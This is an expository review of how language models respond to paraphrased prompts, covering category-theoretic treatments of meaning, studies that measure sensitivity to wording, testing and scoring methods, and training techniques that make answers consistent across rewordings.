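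By this definition, "Darwin wrote" and "Darwin authored" have quite different meanings. Their rows are (0, 1, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and no column has a positive entry in both. Adding more texts to the table wouldn't create such a column, because no text begins with both phrases. The same is true of any two phrasings, unless one begins with the other. By their rows, "Darwin authored" is no closer to "Darwin wrote" than "The soup is hot" is.

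The table counts only extensions to the right, which are the ones a language model generates. In the 2021 paper, y can contain x anywhere, so one essay can extend both phrases. Their meanings still differ, because the column for "Darwin wrote" has a 1 in that phrase's own row but a 0 in the row for "Darwin authored", which "Darwin wrote" doesn't contain. Two texts can have the same row only if each contains the other, which makes them identical.

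Bradley and colleagues measure how far one meaning f is contained in another meaning g by taking the smallest ratio g(c)/f(c) over all texts c, capped at 1. If f is the row for "Darwin wrote" and g is the row for "Darwin", the relevant ratios are 0.2/1 and 0.02/0.1, so the result is 0.2, the probability on the original arrow from "Darwin" to "Darwin wrote". The enriched Yoneda lemma guarantees that the comparison always returns the original probability, with the arrow reversed. Moving from texts to meanings therefore preserves every distinction between texts.

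Rows can be combined in ways that texts can't. Taking the larger entry in each column gives a meaning for "x or y", and Bradley and colleagues suggest combining "he" and "she" this way to get a gender-neutral pronoun. For the two Darwin phrases, the result is (0, 1, 1, 0.1), which fully contains both original meanings. This represents both paraphrases as a single object, but someone has to choose which rows to combine.

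Another operation represents implication, and paraphrases should imply each other. But the implication from x to y has the value 0 in any context that contains x without y. For example, in the context "My chihuahua is sick today", the implication from "My chihuahua is sick" to "My dog is sick" has the value 0. The operation tracks which strings occur together, but a valid inference often leads to a string that isn't in the text.

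### Distances and magnitude

The 2021 paper doesn't say how to compute π from an actual model. *The Magnitude of Categories of Texts Enriched by Language Models* (Bradley and Vigneaux, 2025) does this for extensions to the right. It defines π(y | x) as the product of the next-token probabilities for the tokens that extend x to y, and it includes start and end markers and a maximum length.

They also show when π is a probability distribution. The top row of the table adds up to 1.23 because its entries describe overlapping events. For example, a model that produces "Darwin wrote books" must first produce "Darwin wrote". The texts at which generation can stop, either at an end marker or at the maximum length, don't overlap. Bradley and Vigneaux prove that the probabilities of these texts add up to 1 for every unfinished prompt.

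The same numbers give distances in Lawvere's sense if we set

d(x, y) = −ln π(y | x).

The distance from "Darwin" to "Darwin wrote" is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, and the distance from "Darwin wrote" to "Darwin wrote books" is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. The distance from "Darwin" to "Darwin wrote books" is their sum, −ln 0.02 = 3.91. A text is close to its likely continuations and infinitely far from texts that don't extend it. "Darwin wrote" and "Darwin authored" are therefore infinitely far apart in both directions, whereas a distance suited to invariance would be zero or close to zero between them.

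Bradley and Vigneaux's main result concerns magnitude, a number that describes the effective size of an enriched category. For a scale t > 0, they show that the magnitude is

Mag(t) = #T + (t − 1) Σₓ H_t(pₓ), with H_t(p) = (1 − Σₐ p(a)ᵗ)/(t − 1).

Here #T is the number of possible outputs, the sum runs over every text the model can still extend, and pₓ is the next-token distribution after x. H_t measures uncertainty and approaches Shannon entropy, the standard measure, as t approaches 1.

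For example, suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.5, answers "no" with probability 0.4 and stops without answering with probability 0.1, and always stops after an answer. At t = 2, H₂ = 1 − (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 0.58, so the magnitude is 3 + 0.58 = 3.58. A model that always answers "yes" has a magnitude of 3. The slope of the magnitude at t = 1 is the sum of the Shannon entropies, which is 0.94 for the first model and 0 for the second.

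Magnitude can't show whether a model treats paraphrases alike. Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1 after each of two phrasings of a question. A second model gives the same probabilities after the first phrasing but reverses them after the second, so its answer changes. If the models agree on all other prompts, they have the same magnitude, because H_t doesn't depend on which token has which probability.

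It would be unfair to call this a failure of the project. Math3ma's *Magnitude, Enriched Categories, and LLMs* (2025) explains that the framework describes structure already present in collections of text and wasn't proposed as a good model of language.

### Comparing what comes next

Two different phrasings can share a continuation, which is only the text after the prompt, even though they can't share an extension. For example, "books" can follow both "Darwin wrote" and "Darwin authored". *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager and colleagues, 2023) uses continuations to compare texts. It represents a prompt u by a score M(t | u) for every continuation t. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of t's tokens, which keeps long continuations from scoring low just because they are long.

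To compare prompts u and v, they sample n continuations of each and calculate

d(u, v) ≈ (1/2n) Σ_t |ln M(t | u) − ln M(t | v)|,

where the sum runs over all 2n samples. If "books" has a score of 0.1 after "Darwin wrote" and 0.2 after "Darwin authored", it contributes |ln 0.1 − ln 0.2| = 0.69 to the sum. The distance is zero if every sampled continuation has the same score after both prompts, so different texts can coincide. Liu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 continuations per prompt were enough. Their distances agreed well with human judgments of similarity and did better than other methods that need no special prompts or further training.

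They considered using the probability that v follows u, which is close to what Bradley and colleagues put on their arrows, but rejected it because a likely continuation of a sentence needn't mean the same thing as the sentence. They also found the next token alone inadequate, because common words such as "The" are often the most likely next token whatever the prompt means.

Liu and colleagues also test for entailment. For each continuation, they take the lower of its scores for u and v, then check whether these lower scores are closer to the scores for u or to those for v. If the scores for v are closer, they conclude that u entails v. Otherwise, they conclude that v entails u. The test therefore gives a single direction even for paraphrases, which entail each other, and for unrelated sentences, neither of which entails the other.

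Comparing continuations shows which texts a model treats alike, but these texts may differ in meaning. If we defined "same meaning" as "same continuations", every model would by definition be invariant to every change that preserves meaning. The distance is more useful once someone has judged two prompts to be paraphrases, because it then measures how differently the model treats them. It can be large for good paraphrases, for example if the more formal prompt gets a more formal reply. It can also be small for texts with different meanings, such as "2 + 2 =" and "1 + 3 =".

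*On the Power of Foundation Models* (Yuan, 2022) treats two inputs as the same object if the model's internal state is identical for both. For a language model, an arrow runs from X to Y if appending tokens can take the model from its state after X to its state after Y. The arrow records the distribution of continuations after Y.

The state must contain enough information for the model to continue the text. One of Yuan's examples is the key-value cache, which stores numbers for every token a transformer has processed. "Charles Darwin wrote" and "Charles Darwin is the author of" have different numbers of tokens, so their caches differ and the two texts remain separate objects. A coarser state might merge them, but only if each continuation had the same probability after one text as after the other.

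In Yuan's theorem on prompting, a task is a rule that assigns a set of outputs to each input, and a prompt P solves the task exactly when the rule matches P's arrows to all inputs. By the Yoneda lemma, two prompts can solve the same task only if they are isomorphic. If the state is the cache, appending tokens never leads back to an earlier state, so no two different prompts are isomorphic. Each solvable task therefore has only one prompt, and no paraphrase of that prompt solves it. In ordinary use, many wordings of a request work, so "solving a task" must mean something much stricter in the theorem.

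### Declaring paraphrases equivalent

*A Rose by Any Other Name Would Smell as Sweet* (Mahadevan, 2025) addresses paraphrases directly. Its main example is the pair "Charles Darwin wrote" and "Charles Darwin is the author of". Mahadevan argues that a language model should give the same next-token probabilities after both phrases but usually doesn't. Mahadevan also points out that earlier categories of text, including the one by Bradley and colleagues, don't address when two sentences mean the same thing.

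"Charles Darwin wrote" and "Charles Darwin is the author of" are interchangeable only when the title or description of a written work comes next. Only the first can continue with "to a friend" or "that species change", so a good model should give different next-token probabilities after the two phrases.

Mahadevan starts from a Markov category, in which arrows represent random processes. An arrow f: X → Y takes an input from X and returns a random output in Y. Two processes can run side by side, and every object X has two special arrows:

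- Copying, X → X ⊗ X, turns one item into two identical ones. (X ⊗ X stands for a pair of items from X.)
- Deleting, X → I, discards the item. The object I, called the unit, carries no information.

Running any process and then deleting its output has to be the same as deleting the input, because probabilities add up to 1. Copying doesn't have to obey a similar rule. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, asking once and copying the answer gives two answers that always match, but copying the question and asking twice gives answers that match only 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01).

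In Mahadevan's category, the two Darwin phrases are different objects and aren't isomorphic. To treat them as equivalent, Mahadevan borrows the idea of a weak equivalence from homotopy theory, which studies shapes that can be continuously deformed into one another. For example, a disc can be shrunk to a point. The map from the disc to the point has no inverse, because it sends every point of the disc to the same place, but homotopy theorists still count it as a weak equivalence. Similarly, Mahadevan proposes to count an arrow between paraphrases as a weak equivalence even if it has no inverse.

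The next step is to turn the weak equivalences into true isomorphisms. This produces a category of fractions, named after a similar construction in arithmetic. The number 2 has no multiplicative inverse among the whole numbers, so we add 1/2 and everything that follows from it. For a category of texts, the construction has four steps:

1. Choose a class Σ of arrows to count as weak equivalences.
2. For each arrow w: x → y in Σ, add a reverse arrow w⁻¹: y → x.
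3. Let the new arrows be all chains of original and reverse arrows that fit end to end.
4. Treat w followed by w⁻¹, and w⁻¹ followed by w, as doing nothing, and compose original arrows as before.

If Σ contains an arrow w from "Charles Darwin wrote" to "Charles Darwin is the author of", the two phrases become isomorphic. Any arrow v from the first phrase then has a counterpart from the second, given by w⁻¹ followed by v.

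This doesn't make a language model treat the phrases alike. By the universal property of the category of fractions, a functor on the original category carries over to the new one if it already sends every arrow in Σ to an isomorphism. Suppose F sends each text to the model's next-token distribution, and the only arrows between distributions are identities. Then F can send w to an arrow only if the two phrases have the same distribution. A model that responds differently to the two phrases therefore doesn't give such a functor on the new category.

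Σ must also contain only exact equivalences. A chain of arrows in Σ becomes an isomorphism too, so a chain of loose paraphrases would again make "scalding soup" equivalent to "lukewarm soup".

### One class for every sentence

Mahadevan also defines classes of sentences without using Σ. Two objects are in the same class if they are connected by a zigzag of arrows, which may point in either direction. These classes correspond to the path components, or separate pieces, of the category's classifying space. This space has a point for each object, an edge for each arrow, a filled triangle for each pair of arrows that compose, and so on in higher dimensions.

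In a Markov category, there is only one class. The unit I is terminal, meaning that every object has exactly one arrow to it, the deletion arrow. Any two sentences are therefore connected by a zigzag such as

"Charles Darwin wrote" → I ← "The soup is hot".

The higher-dimensional structure doesn't distinguish sentences either. Any chain of arrows can be extended by one more arrow to I, so every point, edge and triangle is part of a cone with its tip at I. The whole space is therefore contractible, meaning it can shrink to that tip. It has no holes, so the homotopy groups that Mahadevan defines to detect them are all trivial. The paper then builds an algebraic K-theory group from the classes. Since there is only one class, the paper's formula makes this group trivial too.

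The prefix category has a similar problem if we ignore its probabilities. Every text begins with the start marker, so any two texts are connected through it. Bradley and Vigneaux show that this category has magnitude 1, the same as a single point.

We could avoid the collapse by keeping only arrows between paraphrases. If one pair of arrows joins the two Darwin phrases and another joins "The trip lasts a fortnight" and "The trip lasts fourteen days", we get two classes, as we should. But the category no longer has deletion arrows, so it isn't a Markov category. The classes also depend only on the paraphrases we supply, and a short program can find them by grouping texts linked by chains of those paraphrases, without homotopy theory.

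The category of fractions can keep the deletion arrows and still avoid the collapse, as long as those arrows aren't in Σ and we compare texts by isomorphism instead of connectedness. Here too, someone has to supply the paraphrase arrows, because the definition takes Σ as given.

The paper's most ambitious theorem is that these Markov categories define model categories, a general setting for homotopy theory that Daniel Quillen introduced in 1967. The proof sketch relies on a known result about the category of all simplicial sets, which are shapes built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The weak equivalences in that category compare whole shapes. A sentence is a single point within one shape, so the result doesn't determine which sentences are equivalent.

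In the sketch, Mahadevan also assumes that the shape built from a language model's category is a Kan complex. A shape built from a category in the standard way is a Kan complex only if every arrow has an inverse, and deletion arrows generally don't. Mahadevan acknowledges some of these difficulties and notes that the construction works better when the paraphrases already form a groupoid.

Mahadevan describes the paper as abstract theory, reports no experiments, and doesn't offer it as a practical way to make a model's predictions agree. The case for the programme is that language is full of texts that are different but equivalent, and that homotopy theorists have spent decades developing tools for such objects. These tools might help if Σ came from a few reliable rules instead of a list of pairs. Researchers could then use them to work out which other equivalences follow, and to keep track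 of the different ways two texts are equivalent.

Mahadevan hopes to connect the theory with practical methods such as the nearest-neighbour language model that Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020. That model stores its internal representations of training passages along with the word that followed each one. Given a new prompt, it looks up the most similar passages and mixes their next words with its own prediction:

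p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x).

Suppose the model alone gives "On", the first word of *On the Origin of Species*, a probability of 0.3 after one Darwin phrase and 0.1 after the other, and the stored passages give it 0.5 after both. With λ = 0.25, the mixed probabilities are 0.35 and 0.20. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15, and nobody has to declare the phrases equivalent. With these numbers, the gap closes completely only at λ = 1, when the model's own prediction has no weight.

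## How much current models change their answers under rewording

Recent models still follow the same instruction more reliably in some wordings than in others. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked thirteen models to answer short questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and a program counted the words. The models included GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, and Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives average success rates for eleven models, leaving out two Gemini models whose recorded outputs scored near zero.

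| Instruction | Exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

Some of these instructions are awkward, but people understand them. For each wording they rated, five annotators agreed in at least 90% of their judgments that it required exactly N words. All five read "Your answer should have no length other than N words" this way, yet the models' success rate was 12.2 points lower with it than with the plain instruction.

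Negative phrasing doesn't fully explain the differences. In a further test on nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered success from 54.9% to 36.7%. An "avoid" wording did best when the task was to produce data in a strict format. Wording had less effect on an easier task that let six of the models use 8 to 12 words, where success ranged from 80.6% to 89.4% across three wordings.

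### Flips, spreads and divergences

Researchers measure prompt sensitivity in three main ways:

- The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes between two wordings. Many studies count only changes between right and wrong.
- The spread is the accuracy under the best wording minus the accuracy under the worst.
- A divergence compares the model's whole output distributions. One example is the total variation distance, ½ Σ_y |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|, for two wordings x and x′.

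These measures can disagree. Suppose a model gets questions 1 to 7 of a ten-question test right under one wording, and questions 4 to 10 right under another. Its accuracy is 70% both times, so the spread in accuracy is zero, but six of the ten answers flip between right and wrong. Now suppose rewording a yes-or-no question lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6. The most likely answer doesn't flip, but the total variation distance is 0.3.

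The spread also depends on how many wordings the researcher tries, because an extra wording can widen it but never narrow it. When Zhan and colleagues reran their plain instruction alongside a new set of wordings, it scored 49.2% and the lowest-scoring wording scored 18.7%, a spread of 30.5 points. Model rankings also changed with the wording. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except N."

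Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when rewording changes many individual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing moved the accuracy of four OpenAI models by at most 2.6 points, although some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The paper therefore also reports strict accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right under every paraphrase.

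*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, applied this idea to more than twenty models, mostly small or older ones. Each question had at least five wordings that AI judges had accepted as equivalent, and human checkers agreed with the judges about 97% of the time. For the median model, success depended on the wording for 55% of questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 37% of exam questions (MMLU), and 20–24% of questions in each of three other collections, two on mathematics and one on using software tools.

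On the tool-use questions, GPT-5.4-mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average success rate. With five wordings per question, GPT-5.4-mini's chance of succeeding on all five was 9.6 percentage points higher, but its chance of succeeding on at least one was 6.8 points lower. When choosing between models, success on all five matters more if nobody checks the output, and success on at least one matters more if a program can detect failures and try again.

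### Asking the identical prompt twice

Because random sampling alone can change an answer, a flip rate means little without a baseline from repeating the identical prompt.

Suppose a model is right with probability p under one wording and q under another. Two independent answers, one to each wording, differ in correctness with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers to the same wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which average p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this baseline gives

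p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)².

If a model answers "yes" to a yes/no question with probability p = 0.9 under one wording and q = 0.5 under another, its answers to the two wordings disagree 50% of the time. Repeated answers to the same wording disagree 34% of the time on average, so only the other 16 percentage points come from the change in wording.

Faghih and colleagues measured both rates for four models on three sets of questions, using seven wordings per question and five samples per wording. Answers disagreed more across wordings than across repeats in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for disagreement. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% of the time across repeats. By the formula, the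 excess of 10.6 points corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 0.33 between p and q. That is a large effect, though it may come from a minority of questions whose answers depend heavily on wording.

Even without rewording, some models change their answers much more than others. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) submitted each prompt ten times at a low temperature. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 to 0.98 on two surveys, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. The same flip rate after rewording would therefore be much stronger evidence of sensitivity to wording in Sonnet than in GPT-5.4-mini.

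For answers on a numerical scale, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures variation from sampling and variation from rewording separately. It computes one standard deviation over ten random seeds with a fixed wording, and another over 30 wordings at a temperature of zero.

The baseline, variation across repeats of the same question, has to be calculated the same way as variation across rewordings. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked the two models 15 questions about bird flu and five reframed versions of each, asking every original and reframed question 30 times. They compared answers by embedding similarity, which turns each text into a list of numbers and measures the angle between the lists. GPT-5's answers appeared more consistent across reframings than across repeats. But the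 researchers compared repeats as single answers, while they averaged the 30 answers to each reframing before comparing them, which removes most of the random variation.

Both models' consistency scores, 0.93 to 0.97, also overstate similarity because the researchers rescaled them so that two texts with a similarity of zero score 0.5. Before rescaling, the scores were 0.86 to 0.94.

### Testing without an answer key

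Software testers often don't know the right output for an input, but they can still check a relation between two outputs. For instance, someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can check that a program returns the same value for 1.2 and π − 1.2. This is called metamorphic testing, and *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes its relations as requiring outputs to stay the same or change predictably. Invariance and equivariance are both such relations.

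If the relation is correct and each question has one right answer, a failed test proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one. A pass doesn't prove that either output is right, since both can be wrong in the same way.

The relation is easiest to trust when something other than a language model can check the rewrite. *LGMT* (2026) is a tool that rewrites statements in formal logic and uses a program called a solver to confirm that the old and new versions are equivalent. It then translates the changed statements into English and gives both versions to a model. The tests ran 3,091 groups of related cases on six models. The solver checks only the logic, so a mistake in the English version could still change the problem.

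De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues used metamorphic testing to evaluate seven open models on 19 science and mathematics problems in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026). They used eight transformations: leaving the problem unchanged, paraphrasing it, reordering its facts, expanding it, shortening it, setting it in an academic context, setting it in a business context, and adding a contrast with another scenario. They scored each solution by its embedding similarity to a reference solution, and called a case stable if the transformation changed the score by less than 0.05.

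| Model | Stable cases | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 67.1% | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 67.1% | 0.107 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5% | 0.143 |
| Hermes-4-70B | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.0% | 0.211 |

The table gives little support for the paper's conclusion that larger models are often less robust. In two of the three families with two sizes, Hermes and gpt-oss, the larger model had more stable cases. However, the larger Hermes model also had a larger average change, so the conclusion depends on the measure.

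The sample is also small. The percentages are consistent with 152 cases per model (19 problems times eight transformations), so the two Qwen models differ by only 15 cases. Each case was run once at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the changes must be due to chance. The unchanged prompt could have served as a baseline, but the stability rate apparently counts it as one of the transformations.

A bigger problem is that embedding similarity doesn't measure correctness. Two solutions that differ only in the final number can have almost the same embedding, while two correct solutions in different styles can have quite different ones. The 1,024-token limit may also have cut off answers from models that reason at length.

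Every model's average score fell by between 0.088 and 0.449 when the problem included a contrast. The paper calls this a universal fragility, but says the transformation doesn't strictly preserve meaning and serves as a negative control. The result is evidence that misleading additions distract models, which is a different fault from sensitivity to wording.

### How much comes from the scoring

Early studies reported large effects. Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that formatting changes alone could move a model's score by up to 76 points. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers.

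A common method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of fixed strings, such as "A" and "B", as the next piece of text, without having the model write an answer. If a new template makes the model likely to begin with "The answer is", the probabilities of the bare letters may poorly predict which option it would choose. Other scoring programs search a written answer for a fixed pattern and miss correct answers in a different form.

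Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When they scored answers on ARC-Challenge by comparing string probabilities, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. A well-designed program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions also gave stable results, so an AI judge isn't the only remedy.

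*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports a controlled test of the same idea. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues trained one small model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so that both had seen the same facts. On a set of science questions, the English model scored 5.3 points higher when scoring compared the probabilities of the answer texts. When the models wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

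Better scoring reduces the variation in total accuracy, but many individual answers still change. Hua and colleagues had people check answers to 300 questions, each under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The template therefore affected the result for about a quarter of the questions, though Hua and colleagues present this as evidence of stability.

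The flip rate between two templates can be much lower than that figure. If one of a question's 12 results differs from the rest, 11 of the 66 pairs of templates disagree, and if six are right and six are wrong, 36 pairs do. The overall flip rate between two random templates was therefore between 4.5% and 14.7%. These answers came from always taking the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the flips. However, Faghih and colleagues found that correctness still changed in up to 4.9% of repeats under this procedure.

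The scoring argument also can't explain Zhan and colleagues' results, because counting words doesn't depend on how a model phrases its answer. AI judges follow written prompts too, so rewording those prompts may change their verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates this possibility.

### Where wording matters less

Strong models can be very stable on questions that are easy for them. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, using three different prompts. One asked for the answer, one told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and one allowed only a letter in reply. No model's accuracy differed significantly between prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%.

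Scores that high leave little room for flips. GPT-5 missed 1.2% of the questions in the first condition and 1.4% in the second, so at most 2.6% of its answers can have switched between right and wrong. For a small model that scored 56.7% and 56.6% in two of the conditions, the limit is 86.7%. Ku also changed only the instructions, not the questions, so the study doesn't test paraphrases.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested paraphrases of dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Across 262 checked rewordings, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the living creature first. The test compared averages, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

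Answers on other tasks are less stable. *PROOF* (2026) tested factual questions on 18 model deployments. Adding a neutral instruction to be concise lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B by 26.5 points and raised that of IBM's Granite 3.3 8B by 14.8. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.1 ranked statements about values at a temperature of zero. Its rankings under different paraphrases had a correlation of only 0.10, where 1 would mean the same order. This may be because models have no settled answers to such questions.

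Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably make models more robust to rewording. Faghih and colleagues found that turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models increased the share of school mathematics problems they got right under every wording. On MMLU, it lowered this share by an average of 10.9 points, while accuracy on the original wording fell by 3.0. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found no consistent benefit in models that score behaviour against a written instruction, although reasoning helped GPT-5.1.

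### A bound on the change in output

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the source of these changes inside the network. Let h₀ and h₁ be the lists of numbers that represent two wordings at some layer, and let p(y | h) be the probability of the next token y. If h₀ and h₁ are close, calculus gives

ln p(y | h₁) − ln p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ ln p(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀),

where the gradient ∇ ln p records how fast the log probability changes as each number in h changes. A product of this kind is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so, to the same approximation,

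|ln p(y | h₁) − ln p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ ln p(y | h₀)‖ ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

This resembles the Lipschitz condition for arrows with costs, but the length of the gradient replaces L. If the gradient has length 0.01 and the wordings are 70 apart, the bound is 0.7, so the probability can double or halve.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between templates grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the bound low. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier brings images of the same class closer together.

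A high bound doesn't prove that the output changes much. If h₁ − h₀ is at right angles to the gradient, the estimated change is zero however far apart h₁ and h₀ are. The approximation also becomes unreliable at large distances, and a transformer's activations tend to grow from layer to layer, which would increase the distance even if the wordings were no less alike. Two other results support the explanation. The bound correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, and forcing the two representations to coincide at a chosen layer made the outputs more alike.

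## Training models to answer rewordings alike

We can apply data augmentation to paraphrases by replacing the group with a list of phrasings. People or language models write K versions of each prompt, and training minimises the average loss over these versions. Training can cover all six orderings of three answer options, but K phrasings are a tiny sample of the possible wordings, so the model has to generalise to wordings outside the training set.

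In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) measured how far the benefit of this training extends to other tasks. Sadrieh trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of tasks. The phrasings came from human-written templates. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) used the same models and data in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, published that September, so the two works are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

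Training on many phrasings helped the small models most. Sadrieh and Štefánik scored answers from 0 to 1 by overlap with a reference answer. The score under the worst phrasing rose from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3 0.6B. Extra training on a single phrasing didn't match these gains. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, several of the multi-phrasing methods significantly lowered the score under the worst phrasing. Across methods, the gap between the best and worst phrasings remained at 40–57% of performance.

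Adding phrasings had diminishing returns, and choosing them well was difficult. Even when Sadrieh picked the single best phrasing for each dataset in hindsight, training on it did worse than training on all the phrasings. The two small models agreed on the best phrasing for only about 30% of datasets.

### Adding a penalty for disagreement

Augmentation rewards right answers to each phrasing separately. Two other families of methods add a term that compares the phrasings directly.

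Consistency regularization penalises differences between output distributions. The usual measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½(p + q),

where KL(p ‖ m) = Σ_y p(y) ln(p(y)/m(y)). If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 under one phrasing and 0.5 under another, m gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, and the divergence is about 0.10. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. A method called PPCL, which Qiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds this penalty to the ordinary loss. In Sadrieh's version, the total is

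L = L_CE + λ · (average of JS(pₖ, pₗ) over all pairs of phrasings),

where L_CE is the usual loss for predicting the right answer. That part is essential, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to everything has no divergence at all.

Contrastive alignment acts on hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the network. Let h represent one example, h⁺ the same example in another phrasing, and each h⁻ a different example with a different answer. CoIN, a 2024 method by Yan and colleagues, adds

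−ln [ e^{s(h, h⁺)/τ} / (e^{s(h, h⁺)/τ} + Σ e^{s(h, h⁻)/τ}) ],

where s is the cosine similarity and τ is a small constant. One of the h⁻ examples uses the same phrasing as h, so the network can't lower this loss by grouping prompts that merely look alike. With τ = 0.05, a similarity of 0.9 to h⁺ and 0.8 to each of two h⁻ examples gives a loss of 0.24.

Neither penalty reliably beat plain augmentation. In the thesis, PPCL did best on Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single phrasing. For the Llama models, its outputs agreed well across phrasings on familiar tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks.

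CoIN had a different problem because it takes the hidden state h at the end of the answer. By then the input already includes the right answer, so the network can probably lower the loss just by encoding it. Different examples were well separated there, but not at the end of the prompt, where the model has to start answering. Sadrieh then applied the loss at the end of the prompt. This separated the examples at that position, but the score of Qwen3 0.6B fell by 4.4 points and robustness didn't improve, so similar hidden states don't by themselves produce stable answers.

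### When phrasings pull in different directions

A phrasing that works badly for one question may work well for another. Sadrieh measures this with

ρ = 1 − (gap between the best and worst phrasings' average scores) / (average gap between the best and worst phrasings on each question).

Suppose phrasing 1 gets only question 1 right, and phrasing 2 gets only question 2 right. Both average 50%, so the numerator is 0. The gap on each question is 1, so ρ = 1. Across models and test sets, ρ averaged 54%, so the thesis states that the interaction of phrasing and example explains 54% of per-example variability. The figure is a ratio of ranges, not a share of variance, and haphazard changes count as interaction. Still, it shows that replacing one bad template would leave much of the problem unsolved.

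The thesis looks for a cause in the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. For 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings of the same examples produced gradients with opposite signs. Averaging the phrasings' gradients reduced their length by about a fifth.

These numbers indicate less conflict than they seem to. If a coin flip set the direction of each phrasing's gradient on each weight, at least two of the five phrasings would conflict on 1 − 2(½)⁵ = 94% of weights. The gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, and averaging five vectors of equal length with that similarity gives a vector √((1 + 4 × 0.54)/5) = 0.79 times as long. The similarity already explains the loss of a fifth, so the loss isn't further evidence of conflict. Some cancellation is even desirable, since the parts that cancel may be specific to one phrasing.

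Better evidence comes from changing how the gradients are combined. Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES first sets the smallest fifth of each phrasing's gradients to zero. For each weight, it then finds the sign with the larger total and averages only the gradients with that sign. If four phrasings give one weight gradients of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.4, Prompt-TIES averages the first three to get 0.4, while a plain average of all four gives 0.2. Prompt-DARE is similar but drops gradients at random.

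On the two small models, merging gradients this way nearly halved the variance of scores across phrasings of the same question. It lowered accuracy somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B but not on Qwen3 0.6B. The advantage disappeared on the two 8B models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights. Gradient conflict was just as common in Llama 3.1 8B, at 63% of weights, so conflict alone doesn't predict whether merging will help.

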